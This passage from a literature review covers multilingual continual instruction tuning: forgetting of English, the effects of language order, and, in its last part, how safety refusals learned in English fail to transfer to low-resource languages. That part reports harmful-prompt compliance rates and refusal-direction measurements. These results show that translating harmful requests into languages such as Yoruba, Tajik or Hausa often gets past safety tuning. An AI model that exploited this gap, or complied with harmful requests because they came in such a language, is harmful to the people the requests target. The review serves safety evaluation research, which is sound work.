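| Basque only | 28.89 | 20.12 |
| Basque with English throughout | 34.14 | 43.43 |
| Basque, with English in the first 1,000 steps only | 35.12 | 42.94 |
| Basque only, with averaged weights | 34.89 | 42.66 |
| Basque only, with LoRA | 28.03 | 39.61 |

Without English, the Copain score fell almost to zero within the first few steps, then recovered slowly and never regained half of what it lost. Picking an item from each list at random would score about 31%, so even at the end the model often failed to pick an item from the list. It predicted Basque text almost equally well with and without English. The difference on Basque questions became visible only after about 3,000 steps, long after the Copain score fell.

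The weights showed the same timing. By step 100, the model without English had moved seven times as far from its starting weights as the model with English, and by step 1,000 it had moved 15 times as far. Since the harm happens at the start, English should be necessary only then, and the fourth row supports this. Using English in only the first 1,000 steps did as well as using it throughout, though it scored higher on Copain in Arabic (39.66 to 32.60) and slightly lower on the language tests in Indonesian.

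The row with averaged weights is stronger evidence about cause than anything in the drift analysis, because Elhady and colleagues intervened on the suspected cause, the movement of the weights. After each step they replaced the new weights with a blend of 92% old and 8% new. This limited the movement without adding any English, and the skill survived. It is hard to get the amount of restriction right, though. LoRA moved the weights least and kept most of the Copain score, but the model barely improved on Basque questions. Lower learning rates slowed the learning of Basque without saving the skill.

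Keeping English in the training data doesn't fully protect against forgetting either. In Arabic and Indonesian, the Copain score fell to 32.60 and 30.79 even with English throughout, about the level of random guessing. By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B, which already predicted Basque text well, lost almost nothing on Copain without English. The loss seems to depend on how large a shift the second stage is for the model, and a familiar language may be only a small shift for a modern multilingual model.

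None of these tests measures English directly, since Copain uses numbers and letters and the other questions are in the new language. The result also may not carry over to instruction tuning, where the data already contain tasks and answers and the learning rate is often much lower.

### Pairing the languages in every batch

In *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025), English never leaves the training data, so the method, CLO for short, is joint tuning with a different loss. The data are 6,400 English instruction pairs and their machine translations into one target language. For an English question, the method teaches the model to prefer the English answer to the translated one. For a question in Swahili it teaches the reverse. The full loss is:

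L = λ × L(ordinary, target language) + (1 − λ) × L(preference)

The preference part is −log σ(z_en) − log σ(z_sw), averaged over the data, where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the Swahili question x_sw:

z_sw = β × [log(π(y_sw | x_sw) / π₀(y_sw | x_sw)) − log(π(y_en | x_sw) / π₀(y_en | x_sw))]

Here π is the probability the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability a frozen reference model gives it, and β sets the strength. z_sw rises when training increases the probability of the Swahili answer, relative to the reference model, more than that of the English answer. z_en is the same measure with the languages swapped. Training updates only the attention layers.

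Models tuned on the English pairs alone are the useful baseline for English. The table gives English accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU, for ordinary joint tuning and for CLO with each added language.

| Base model | English pairs only | Chinese: ordinary | Chinese: CLO | Korean: ordinary | Korean: CLO | Swahili: ordinary | Swahili: CLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.40 | 29.78 | 31.24 | 26.01 | 31.54 | 28.99 | 30.14 |
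| Llama-2-13B | 41.81 | 42.47 | 47.20 | 37.69 | 44.14 | 36.77 | 41.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.13 | 53.00 | 57.55 | 50.61 | 55.57 | 44.48 | 55.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.67 | 52.11 | 58.74 | 34.11 | 50.95 | 49.95 | 50.73 |

Ordinary joint tuning with Chinese did not lower English scores in any of the four models. Joint tuning with Korean lowered them in three models, and with Swahili in all four, though by less than a point in two of them. English scores can therefore fall without a second stage, even when half the data is English. With CLO, English matched or exceeded the English-only model in 11 of the 12 cases and fell 0.13 points short in the other. These are single runs, and Mistral's 16-point fall after ordinary joint tuning with Korean is too large to trust without a repeat.

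On open-ended questions, GPT-4o rated the CLO version of Llama-3-8B better than the ordinarily tuned one in 83.0% of Swahili comparisons and 61.4% of English ones. For Llama-3-8B in Swahili, CLO with 400 pairs was enough to match ordinary tuning on 6,400, while Llama-2-7B took 1,600 pairs. With Mistral, however, CLO raised reading comprehension in Korean from 29.2% to 48.0% but lowered it in English from 70.6% to 58.8%.

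Part of the benefit probably comes from telling the model which language to use, since the paired answers have the same content. When Lee, Hong and colleagues also added the English pairs to the ordinary part of the loss, the win rate rose by 2.4 points in English and fell by 8.5 in Swahili. They didn't test the method on instruct models or in a second stage without English pairs.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

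OLMo 2 would suit such an experiment because its tuning data are public. A researcher could tune its base model on Alpaca, on OpenOrca or on OLMo's own English instruction data, and then tune each of the three resulting models on translations of each dataset, keeping the size and languages the same. Three of the nine combinations would pair a dataset with its own translation. Aggarwal and colleagues already measured the similarity of two of the other pairs, at 0.792 for Alpaca followed by MOpenOrca and 0.774 for OpenOrca followed by MultiAlpaca, but they report no training runs on either.

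If similarity between the two stages' data protects English, each model, including the one with the highest starting score, should lose the least English performance when its second stage uses a translation of its own first-stage data. If the starting score matters instead, losses should track it whichever translation is used. Stopping some first stages early would give models with the same first-stage data but different starting scores. The released OLMo instruct model could go through the same second stages, to show what its makers' further training adds.

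The same second stages should also run on untranslated English data. If Alpaca in English damages an instruct model as much as Alpaca in 11 languages does, the loss has little to do with languages. To test whether drift causes the loss, some runs should train on the same data while holding the activations on English prompts close to their first-stage values. English should survive in these runs if drift causes the loss rather than only accompanying it. Each combination needs several random seeds, and the scoring has to distinguish wrong answers from correct answers in an unexpected format. Otherwise, a run like Llama's would again be impossible to interpret.

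## Which other languages are lost, and whether their order matters

If a developer adds Korean, Swahili and Urdu in successive years, the Urdu stage can lower the model's scores in Korean and Swahili as well as in English. The second stage in the Aggarwal study trained on 11 languages at once, so it can't show whether their order would have mattered. The closest experiments use classification, translation or plain text instead of instructions, so their results apply to instruction tuning only by analogy.

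### Sudden collapse in long sequences

Praharaj and Matveeva (2022), in *On Robust Incremental Learning over Many Multilingual Steps*, tuned multilingual BERT to judge whether an Amazon review was positive or negative. They ran three random sequences of 50 stages, and each stage used 100 reviews of one kind of product in one of six languages. With ordinary settings, the model began labelling almost every review negative, whatever the language, at stage 2 in one sequence, stage 17 in another and stage 23 in the third, and it never recovered.

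They could not link the collapses to any language or product. Their cure was a training setting that gives lower layers smaller updates:

Learning rate of layer k − 1 = ζ × learning rate of layer k

With ζ at 0.75 and 12 layers, the bottom layer learns at about 4% of the top layer's rate. Values of 0.75 or 0.85 raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from between 35 and 49 to about 85. Adding translated reviews to each stage did much less. With the reviews but without the smaller updates, the collapses came at stages 6, 15 and 22, later in one sequence and slightly earlier in the other two.

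This particular collapse won't recur in instruction tuning, because a model that writes whole answers can't fail by choosing one label every time. But in any study of language order, if training is unstable, whichever language happens to come just before a collapse will look harmful.

### The last language in the sequence

A year later, Gogoulou, Lesort and colleagues (2023) varied the order in pretraining in *Continual Learning Under Language Shift*. They trained models of 126 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, first on English and then on Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian in every possible order, with the same amount of text per language. The table gives the final loss on English text, where lower is better. Each cell has two values because the two middle languages can come in either order.

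| Last of the four languages | 126 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 3.16, 3.17 | 2.62, 2.59 |
| Norwegian | 3.35, 3.35 | 2.72, 2.70 |
| Icelandic | 4.31, 4.31 | 3.55, 3.53 |
| (English only) | 3.45 | 2.79 |

Swapping the middle languages changed the English loss by at most 0.03, while replacing the last language changed it by up to 1.15. Models trained on Danish or Norwegian last were better at English than models trained only on English.

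Much of the damage was also reversible. In the largest model, training on Icelandic straight after English raised the English loss from 2.79 to 3.89, and training on Danish then lowered it to 2.61. Gogoulou and colleagues attribute part of this recovery to accidental English replay, since about 1.3% of the Danish examples and 3.2% of the Norwegian ones were in English, compared with 0.5% of the Icelandic ones.

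Icelandic had no such help, since at most one example in 100,000 in the other languages' data was Icelandic. Its loss rose from 2.26 to 4.30 after a Danish stage and to 4.10 after a Norwegian one. Stray text can't be the whole explanation, because the Norwegian data contained more than twice as much English as the Danish data, yet Danish helped English more. Gogoulou and colleagues conclude that a combination of stray text and similar syntax best fits their results.

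*On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of forgetting in models pretrained on two languages in sequence. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on one language for 64,000 steps, then on another for 64,000 more. Loss on the first language rose sharply after the switch and stayed high, but it did not rise when the second half of training mixed both languages equally. With English first, the increase was smallest when Dutch followed and largest when Greek did.

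Some knowledge of the first language remained. In people, hearing a passive sentence makes another passive more likely, even in a different language. This is called structural priming. Arnett and colleagues tested for it in the models' sentence probabilities and still found it in all the Dutch and Spanish models at the end of training, although it was weaker than in the mixed models. Shared grammar that outlasts the switch might help explain why later training in a related language can restore a lost one so quickly.

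Instruction tuning should change a model much less than these experiments did, because it uses far less text and starts from a model that has usually seen all the languages together. The strong influence of the final stage is the result most likely to carry over. A developer who tunes in stages should probably worry more about which languages are in the final stage than about the order of the earlier ones.

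### Languages that seem to harm earlier ones

*What Causes Knowledge Loss in Multilingual Language Models?* (Khelli, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to 52 languages. As in the M'hamdi study, the task was to tag the details in a request. The model was XLM-R, which, like multilingual BERT, reads text but doesn't generate it. Every language had about 11,500 training sentences, so differences between languages can't come from the amount of tuning data. The study used five language orders. The first ran roughly from the languages with the most text in XLM-R's pretraining data to those with the least, and the other four were shuffled, with one adjustment to the last.

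Joint training reached an average F1 of 75.0, compared with 73.0 for separate models and 66.2 for training on one language after another. The average over the languages learned so far fell most after training on Chinese, Japanese and Traditional Chinese. In the first order, for instance, scores dropped in many languages after training on Chinese, which came 18th. Japanese, which had come seventh, improved, probably because its writing uses Chinese characters.

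German appeared to be the most helpful language, but Khelli and colleagues suspect that its position explains this. German came directly after Japanese in one order and directly after Chinese in another, which supports their suspicion. If scores rebound after a harmful stage, as English scores did after Icelandic, almost any European language in that position would have looked helpful.

In the fifth order, they moved the harmful languages towards the end, putting Traditional Chinese, Chinese and Japanese in positions 47 to 49. They give no separate results for this order, so the study doesn't show what the move changed. The Nordic results suggest this could backfire. Postponing a harmful language protects the model during the earlier stages, but leaves little training afterwards to repair the damage. A developer who cares only about the finished model might do better to train on such languages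 early.

The study is also weaker evidence about which languages are lost than its conclusions suggest. Khelli and colleagues report that languages in non-Latin scripts are more prone to forgetting. They base this largely on a measure they call multi-hop backward transfer, which for the language trained at stage i is:

Average score after stage i − average score after stage i − h − 1

The averages cover all the languages learned so far, and h sets how far back the comparison goes. A strongly negative value for Japanese therefore means that scores in general fell over the stages ending with Japanese, which doesn't show that the model forgot Japanese. Their final scores for groups of languages are more direct. They group languages by "vitality", which reflects numbers of speakers, available data and presence online. Sequential training scored below joint training by 9.7 points for the low group,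 8.2 for the middle group and 9.2 for the high group. On this task, widely used languages lost about as much as small ones.

### Relatedness and script

*Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (Owodunni and Kumar, 2025) reports a case in which a new language did more harm to its close relatives than to other languages, the opposite of what one would expect. Owodunni and Kumar used continued pretraining to add Galician, Swahili or Urdu to Llama 3.1 8B, with about 1.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each. Llama 3.1 officially supports eight languages, including Spanish and Portuguese, which are close to Galician, and Hindi, which is close to Urdu. Swahili has no relative among the eight.

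Galician gave the best balance between learning the new language and keeping the old ones. Swahili also did well, but Urdu did worst on both counts and harmed Hindi, a related language. Hindi accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was 49.0% before training, 48.1% after Galician, 46.8% after Swahili and 42.0% after Urdu.

Owodunni and Kumar attribute the forgetting to Urdu's script. Hindi and Urdu share much of their grammar and vocabulary, but Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script, which Llama 3.1's tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) breaks into many small fragments. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, which the tokenizer handles well. Qwen 2.5 supports Arabic, and it kept more of its earlier languages after Urdu than after Swahili. This makes the explanation plausible, but the evidence comes from only one language with a poorly supported script.

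Script doesn't fully explain other results either. Greek has its own alphabet, and as a second language it did the most harm to English in the Arnett study, yet Khelli and colleagues list it among the languages that best preserved earlier ones. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026) reports an experiment that taught English models German or Finnish. With both languages, English activations in the main layers stayed fairly close to their earlier values (similarity of 0.76 to 0.87). German is related to English and Finnish isn't, but the differences between their effects were small and inconsistent. The layer that turns tokens into numbers changed almost completely in both cases.

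Similarity between languages can also spread damage. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning, the deliberate removal of something a model knows, and found that syntactic similarity best predicted how far the removal carried over to other languages. Languages that share more inside a model benefit more from each other's training, but may also be harmed more by it. For instruction tuning, it therefore seems safer to check how well the tokenizer handles a new language than to rely on its language family.

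### In series, merged or together

Owodunni and Kumar also compared ways of adding two languages. They used LoRA to train the first ten and last two of Llama's 32 layers, plus the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back, and froze the rest. The reason, as with PROM, is that the middle layers work largely in English.

In the parallel version, Galician and Swahili text arrive together in one run. In the series version, the second language's training starts from the model that has learned the first, and the developer then applies only part of the change:

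Final model = M₁ + λ × (M₂ − M₁)

M₁ is the model after training on the first language, M₂ is the model after training on the second, and λ is 0.5. The merged version averages the weights of two copies of the original model, each trained on one of the languages, so there is no order to choose.

The table shows average accuracy on four tests of inference, paraphrase recognition and common sense, calculated from the published scores for each language. Random guessing would give about 46%.

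| Llama 3.1 8B | Swahili | Galician | Languages already supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.8 | 58.3 | 65.6 |
| Galician only | 47.5 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Galician, then Swahili at full strength | 55.5 | 48.8 | 57.9 |
| Galician, then Swahili at half strength | 53.9 | 59.2 | 63.1 |
| Swahili, then Galician at half strength | 52.0 | 61.5 | 63.5 |
| Merged | 53.7 | 61.5 | 64.1 |
| Both in one run | 56.8 | 63.5 | 63.5 |

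The third row is the clearest case of one added language displacing another. Galician gained about five points in its own stage, then lost 14 in the Swahili stage, ending well below its starting score. Applying half of the Swahili change avoided most of this loss, but the model also learned less Swahili. Owodunni and Kumar appear to have chosen the value of 0.5 using these same tests, so the half-strength results are probably slightly too favorable.

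At half strength, each language scored about two points higher when it was added last. This agrees with their conclusion that gains shift towards the most recent language, although one of the four tests, XCOPA, showed the reverse for both languages. They also conclude that adding the related language second, as in Swahili then Galician, preserves more. But the advantage in the already supported languages is only 0.4 points, too small to support a rule about order from single runs.

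The paper describes merging as matching or beating the single run. Averaged over all the languages tested, merging was 0.1 points behind on inference, 0.2 ahead on XCOPA and 1.7 behind on the other common-sense test. The summary table puts merging ahead on paraphrases, but merging's scores there are identical to the untrained model's in every language except German. The appendix has different scores, which put merging 0.6 points behind. Merging keeps the old languages slightly better than the single run but teaches the new ones less. Swahili gains about one point and Galician three, compared with four and five in the single run. Averaging halves the change that each language made, so some of this is expected.

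Which layers to freeze is less settled than Owodunni and Kumar's method implies. They compared seven combinations of trained layers for Swahili, including the one they chose, and the average inference scores were all between 47.7 and 48.8. *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages from Large Language Models* (2026) reports that forgetting occurs mainly in the lower layers of the encoder, the part of a model that reads the input. The small learning rates that prevented collapse in the Praharaj study protect those lower layers, which Owodunni and Kumar do not freeze.

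They also made an instruct model with some knowledge of the new language, without further instruction tuning. They subtracted the original base model's weights from the adapted model's, scaled the difference by 0.7 and added it to Llama's published instruct model. Inference scores improved in all three languages. Arithmetic improved in Swahili and Urdu but got worse in Galician, and knowledge scores fell in Urdu and Galician. A developer could try the same method with separately tuned instruction models, one per language, but these results don't show that it would work.

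### Model size, data size and the language of the reply

A single stage of tuning can also damage performance in the languages it leaves out. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Danni Liu and Jan Niehues tuned models on some translation directions and tested them on others. They conclude that forgetting depends mainly on the model's size relative to the tuning data.

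To test the effect of data size, they tuned models on samples of different sizes from one collection that pairs English with Javanese, Malay and Tagalog. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, performance hardly changed. With 120,000, it began to fall, especially for translation into a language absent from the tuning data, and with 1.2 million the forgetting was severe. Model size also mattered, with the larger model forgetting less. On the full 54 million sentence pairs, a translation model with about 0.2 billion parameters fell from 60.5 to 53.0 on COMET, an automatic score of translation quality, when translating between languages it had only seen paired with English. The version with 0.6 billion parameters improved in the same translation directions.

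Gogoulou and colleagues found that forgetting did not depend on model size between 126 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The two results may still be compatible, because all three model sizes were probably small relative to their data. Each Nordic stage contained roughly 74 billion tokens, more than 50 for every parameter of the largest model. A typical instruction-tuning stage has tens or hundreds of thousands of examples for a model of several billion parameters, so forgetting caused by the volume of new data should be milder.

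Liu and Niehues also argue that the ability to follow instructions protects a model more than its architecture does. They tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B once with written instructions naming the target language and once with special tokens naming it. Averaged over four directions into Indonesian, which was not in the tuning data, COMET was 64.0 before tuning, 65.3 after tuning with written instructions and 60.9 after tuning with tokens. The experiment shows that how a model is told which language to write in matters. It is weaker evidence about architecture, because they had no model of the other type that could follow written instructions.

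Their result for Llama-3-8B is the most relevant to instruction tuning. They tuned the model on 117,000 sentence pairs, all with English on one side, then asked it to translate directly between the other languages, such as German into Czech. The share of outputs in the right language fell from 85.1% to 22.1%, and COMET fell from 63.8 to 57.2. When they wrote the instructions in the target language instead of English, in both tuning and testing, 82.0% of outputs were in the right language and COMET rose to 70.9. The model could evidently still write Czech, but tuning had taught it to answer German input in English. The same could happen in instruction tuning if one language's examples always have English answers.

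In these translation runs, LoRA led to about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. Owodunni and Kumar found that LoRA clearly helped in continued pretraining. After the Swahili stage, the average inference score over nine languages was 41.0 with full training and 46.8 with LoRA, compared with 47.6 before. Khelli and colleagues found the opposite. A single LoRA adapter trained on 52 languages in turn scored 60 to 61, while full sequential training scored 66, although they also used a learning rate ten times lower for LoRA. Training a separate adapter for each language avoided the problem and scored 72 to 73, about the same as separate full models.

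### The missing test

To settle the question for instruction tuning, a researcher would need to train on translations of the same instructions in every language, vary only the order of the languages, and publish every language's score after every stage. Spanish, Portuguese, Swahili, Hindi, Urdu and Japanese would be enough to begin with. Spanish and Portuguese share a family and a script, Spanish and Swahili share only a script, and Hindi and Urdu are close relatives with different scripts. Japanese has no close relative in the group.

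With six orders, each language can take every position once and directly follow every other language once. The researcher can then separate a language's effect from that of its position, which Khelli and colleagues could not do for German. In the score matrix, R(i,j) − R(i−1,j) is the change in the score for language j caused by stage i. Averaging these changes over the orders would show which languages harm which others. The researcher should also count replies in the wrong language separately from poor answers, since the two need different remedies. The experiment should include a joint run on the same data with the same number of updates.

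Three random seeds would bring the total to 108 short training stages. Aggarwal and colleagues trained on 11 languages in about four hours on four A100 processors. At that rate, one language would take about 22 minutes and the whole experiment about 40 hours, not counting testing. Repeating it with a larger model and ten times the data would show whether order matters only when the tuning data are large relative to the model.

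## How far refusals learned in English reach other languages

Developers do most of their safety tuning in English, and the resulting refusals carry over well to some languages and badly to others. If an instruct model gives harmful answers in Hausa after a Hausa tuning stage, that stage may not be the cause, because the model may have given just as many before.

### GPT-4 in 18 languages

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, gave GPT-4 the same harmful prompts in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. A translation model produced the prompts and turned the answers back into English. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into three groups. Harmless answers recognised the bad intent and refused, harmful ones engaged with the request, and irrelevant ones were nonsense or missed the point. Shen and colleagues calculated two rates:

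Harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

Following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all answers

In the high-resource languages, the harmful rate averaged under 1% and the following rate was almost 100%. In the low-resource languages, the harmful rate averaged 30%, ranging from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo, and the following rate averaged 74%. (Shen and colleagues give 35% and 80% in their introduction, which doesn't match their table.) This version of GPT-4 is several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. But the way the study divides up answers is still useful, because a garbled answer and a refusal are both harmless for very different reasons.

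Measured compliance depends on how irrelevant answers are counted. Out of 100 prompts in Igbo, about 45 got a refusal, 27 a harmful answer and 28 an irrelevant one. The harmful rate leaves out the irrelevant answers, so it is 27 out of 72, or 38%. Dividing by all the prompts gives 27%, and counting every answer except a refusal as compliance gives 55%. The choice can also change which language looks worse. Kamba has a higher harmful rate than Armenian (28% to 26%), but a smaller share of harmful answers across all prompts (18% to 21%).

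The 27% is the best guide to how much harm the model could do in Igbo at the time, and the 45% to how well its refusals carried over. In staged tuning, a later Igbo stage may improve the model's Igbo, which would make some of the irrelevant answers usable. The share of harmful answers could then rise even if the model still refused every request it had refused before.

### Safety tuning on translated data

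Shen and colleagues next tested whether the gap closes when every language has its own safety data. They translated HH-RLHF, a collection of English conversations with human judgements about which answer is better, and tuned Llama-2-7B on all the languages together. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu.

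They first used ordinary supervised tuning, then preference training, in which a reward model trained on the human judgements scored the main model's answers. For comparison, they tested the official chat version of Llama-2-7B, whose maker hasn't said which languages its safety data covered.

The harmful and following rates below are percentages from the paper. The "refused" columns show refusals as a share of all prompts, calculated roughly from those averages.

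| Llama-2-7B | High-resource: harmful | following | refused | Low-resource: harmful | following | refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 33.0 | 7 | 80.4 | 24.8 | 5 |
| Supervised tuning | 57.4 | 37.8 | 16 | 70.6 | 28.2 | 8 |
| Preference training added | 66.0 | 33.8 | 11 | 78.0 | 23.6 | 5 |
| Official chat version | 35.6 | 90.8 | 58 | 57.0 | 36.8 | 16 |

The base model had almost the same harmful rate in high-resource and low-resource languages, so the gap appeared during tuning. Supervised tuning lowered the rate by 20.0 points in high-resource languages and 9.8 in low-resource ones. In the official chat version, the rate was lower by 41.8 and 23.4 points, respectively. Shen and colleagues' printed reductions for high-resource languages are three points larger than the differences between their own before-and-after figures. In low-resource languages, the chat version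 still gave an irrelevant answer to nearly two thirds of the prompts.

Preference training undid part of the gain from supervised training in both high-resource and low-resource languages. This was partly because of the reward model, which picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones. In languages such as Hausa and Kamba, the main model was therefore learning from scores that were close to random.

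When supervised tuning used one language at a time, data in a high-resource language lowered the harmful rate only in high-resource languages, and data in a low-resource language didn't lower it in either group.

Shen and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to pretraining, because the tuning data was balanced across languages. That is plausible, but the translations may also have been worse in the low-resource languages, giving the model poorer examples to learn from. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation added noise, and they lacked the resources for a careful human check.

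Their more direct test is weaker evidence than it seems. They repeated the supervised tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the extra pretraining did not narrow the gap between the two groups.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, also names uneven pretraining as the main obstacle. That conclusion rests partly on the study by Shen and colleagues, so the review isn't fully independent support for it.

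### Refusal rates in newer models

More recent open models refuse harmful requests well in most widely used languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three instruct models on 572 harmful prompts in English and 13 other languages, using Google Translate to translate the prompts from English. They translated the answers back into English and used the WildGuard model to classify each one as refusal or compliance. The table gives compliance rates in percent for nine of the 14 languages.

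| Instruct model | English | Spanish | German | Arabic | Thai | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 8.7 | 13.5 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 14.9 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

All three models complied far more often in Yoruba than in any other language. The amount of text in a language can't be the only factor, because Llama complied more often in Japanese and Korean than in Thai, and both have far more text online than Thai. The model matters too, since Gemma complied less than 8% of the time in every language except Yoruba.

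Only one of the 14 languages is clearly low-resource, so *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. It tested the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table's resource class is a published rating, from 0 to 5, of how much data and software exist for a language.

| Language | Native speakers | Resource class | Compliance rate (%) |
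|---|---|---|---|
| English | 380 million | 5 | 4.9 |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 3 | 24.7 |
| Yoruba | 47 million | 2 | 61.5 |
| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 1 | 87.9 |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 1 | 92.0 |

Compliance is higher in languages of a lower resource class, and the number of speakers doesn't predict it. Five languages and one model are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern matches the GPT-4 results from 2024.

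The highest rates probably overstate the danger. Ivanova defines compliance as anything that isn't a refusal, so a garbled answer in Tajik can count as compliance. Even in Belarusian, which the model writes better, a separate measure of successful attacks was 16%, below the 24.7% compliance rate. Translation errors can also inflate compliance, because a mistranslated prompt may no longer be harmful. Ivanova, who has no native knowledge of Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik, reviewed the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi and was least confident about Bashkir.

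In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. Each rate comes from 14 prompts, so the gap between Yoruba and Igala is only about three answers.

The drop from English is too large to be due to chance alone, but the test design could explain some of it. The English prompts were blunter than those in the other languages. A program counted refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "I can't", which would miss a refusal written in Yoruba. It also treated answers of under 20 words as likely refusals, so a short, garbled reply could be counted as one. The first error lowers the measured refusal rate and the second raises it, and Faruna doesn't estimate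 the size of either. The paper defines "drift" as the loss relative to the English refusal rate, but the scores it reports are plain differences in refusal rates. By its formula, Igala's score would be 0.61 instead of 0.55.

The figures that developers publish by language cover better-resourced languages. According to *Section 8*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful single-turn requests, with minimal differences among Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It refused only 0.06% of harmless requests, so the high rate doesn't come from refusing everything.

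All seven languages have plenty of text, and six of them were also in the 2025 study of smaller models, so the card's figures are weak evidence about Hausa or Twi. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high harmless response rates on single-turn requests but doesn't break that result down by language.

### Reading a refusal signal from hidden states

Behavioural tests can't easily distinguish a model that failed to recognise a harmful request from one that recognised it and answered anyway, so some researchers look at the model's activations while it processes the prompt. Earlier work on English found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in these activations.

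The researcher starts with two sets of English prompts, one harmful and one harmless. They run each prompt through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, when the model has processed the whole prompt but hasn't begun to answer. They average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other:

r_en = average(harmful English prompts) − average(harmless English prompts)

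Averaging cancels out much of what is particular to each prompt and leaves what the harmful ones have in common. The result is the English refusal direction. The researcher then does the same with harmful and harmless prompts in another language, such as Hausa, to get r_ha. Two numbers compare the directions:

Cosine = (r_ha · r_en) / (|r_ha| × |r_en|)

Retained signal = 100 × (r_ha · r_en) / (r_en · r_en)

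The cosine between r_ha and r_en is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The retained signal is how far harmful Hausa prompts move the activations along the English direction, as a percentage of how far harmful English prompts do. It equals 100 times the cosine times the ratio of r_ha's length to r_en's, so it can be low because the directions differ or because r_ha is short relative to r_en.

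Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations have only two values and that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts is (4, 0) in English. If the direction in another language is (1, 0), its cosine with the English direction is 1 and it retains 25% of the signal, so it is the same direction but weaker. If it is (1, 3), it also retains 25%, but the cosine is 0.32 because most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in that language is perpendicular to the English direction.

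### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) used this method on open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They machine-translated questions from Do-Not-Answer, an English set of requests that a model should refuse, and native speakers corrected the translations. The speakers also wrote a second version of each question that sounded more natural in their culture. The table gives the retained signal, in percent, for the corrected translations at layer 16.

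| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

The signal was below 10% in 11 of the 12 cases. In six of those it was negative, so harmful prompts moved the activations slightly away from the English refusal direction. The culturally adapted questions gave similar results. The two versions of the questions moved the activations in nearly the same direction (cosine of 0.95 to 0.996), so unfamiliar cultural references don't explain the weak signal.

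Swahili in Llama is the exception. Its cosine with English was 0.46, and the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was about 59% as large as in English. Native speakers who read the answers also found that Llama refused better in Swahili than in the other three languages, so the signal matches the behaviour. Swahili retained 27% in Llama and −7% in Mistral, so the result depends on the model as well as the language.

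Other results agree less well. Hausa had some of the weakest signals, but the models gave standard refusal phrases a higher probability in Hausa (3.6%) than in the other three languages (about 0.2%). In Mistral, a classifier that Oppong and colleagues trained on English prompts to separate harmful from harmless ones rated many Swahili prompts as harmful, even though the retained signal was negative. Mistral may represent the harmfulness of Swahili requests in a way that the refusal direction doesn't capture.

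One limitation of the measure is that a signal can be missing at one layer and strong at another. Ivanova measured Qwen2.5-14B at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with English. Similarity to English peaked at around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. Oppong and colleagues examined layers 14 to 24, but their main figures are for layer 16, so some of the missing signal could be at other layers.

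Another problem is that the tokenizer breaks some text, including Amharic, into many small pieces. Oppong and colleagues think this distorts the model's activations before the stage that determines whether it refuses. The last token of an Amharic prompt may be a small fragment of a word.

A weak signal also doesn't show whether the model understood the request. Native speakers noted many answers that were neither refusals nor useful help. AfriqueQwen, another model in the study, copied prompts and inserted Bible verses in Twi. Qwen2.5 drifted into French, Wolof or Yoruba on Twi prompts, and into Chinese or Japanese on Amharic ones. But Mistral understood one harmful request and complied in fluent, grammatical Swahili, so poor comprehension can't account for every failure.

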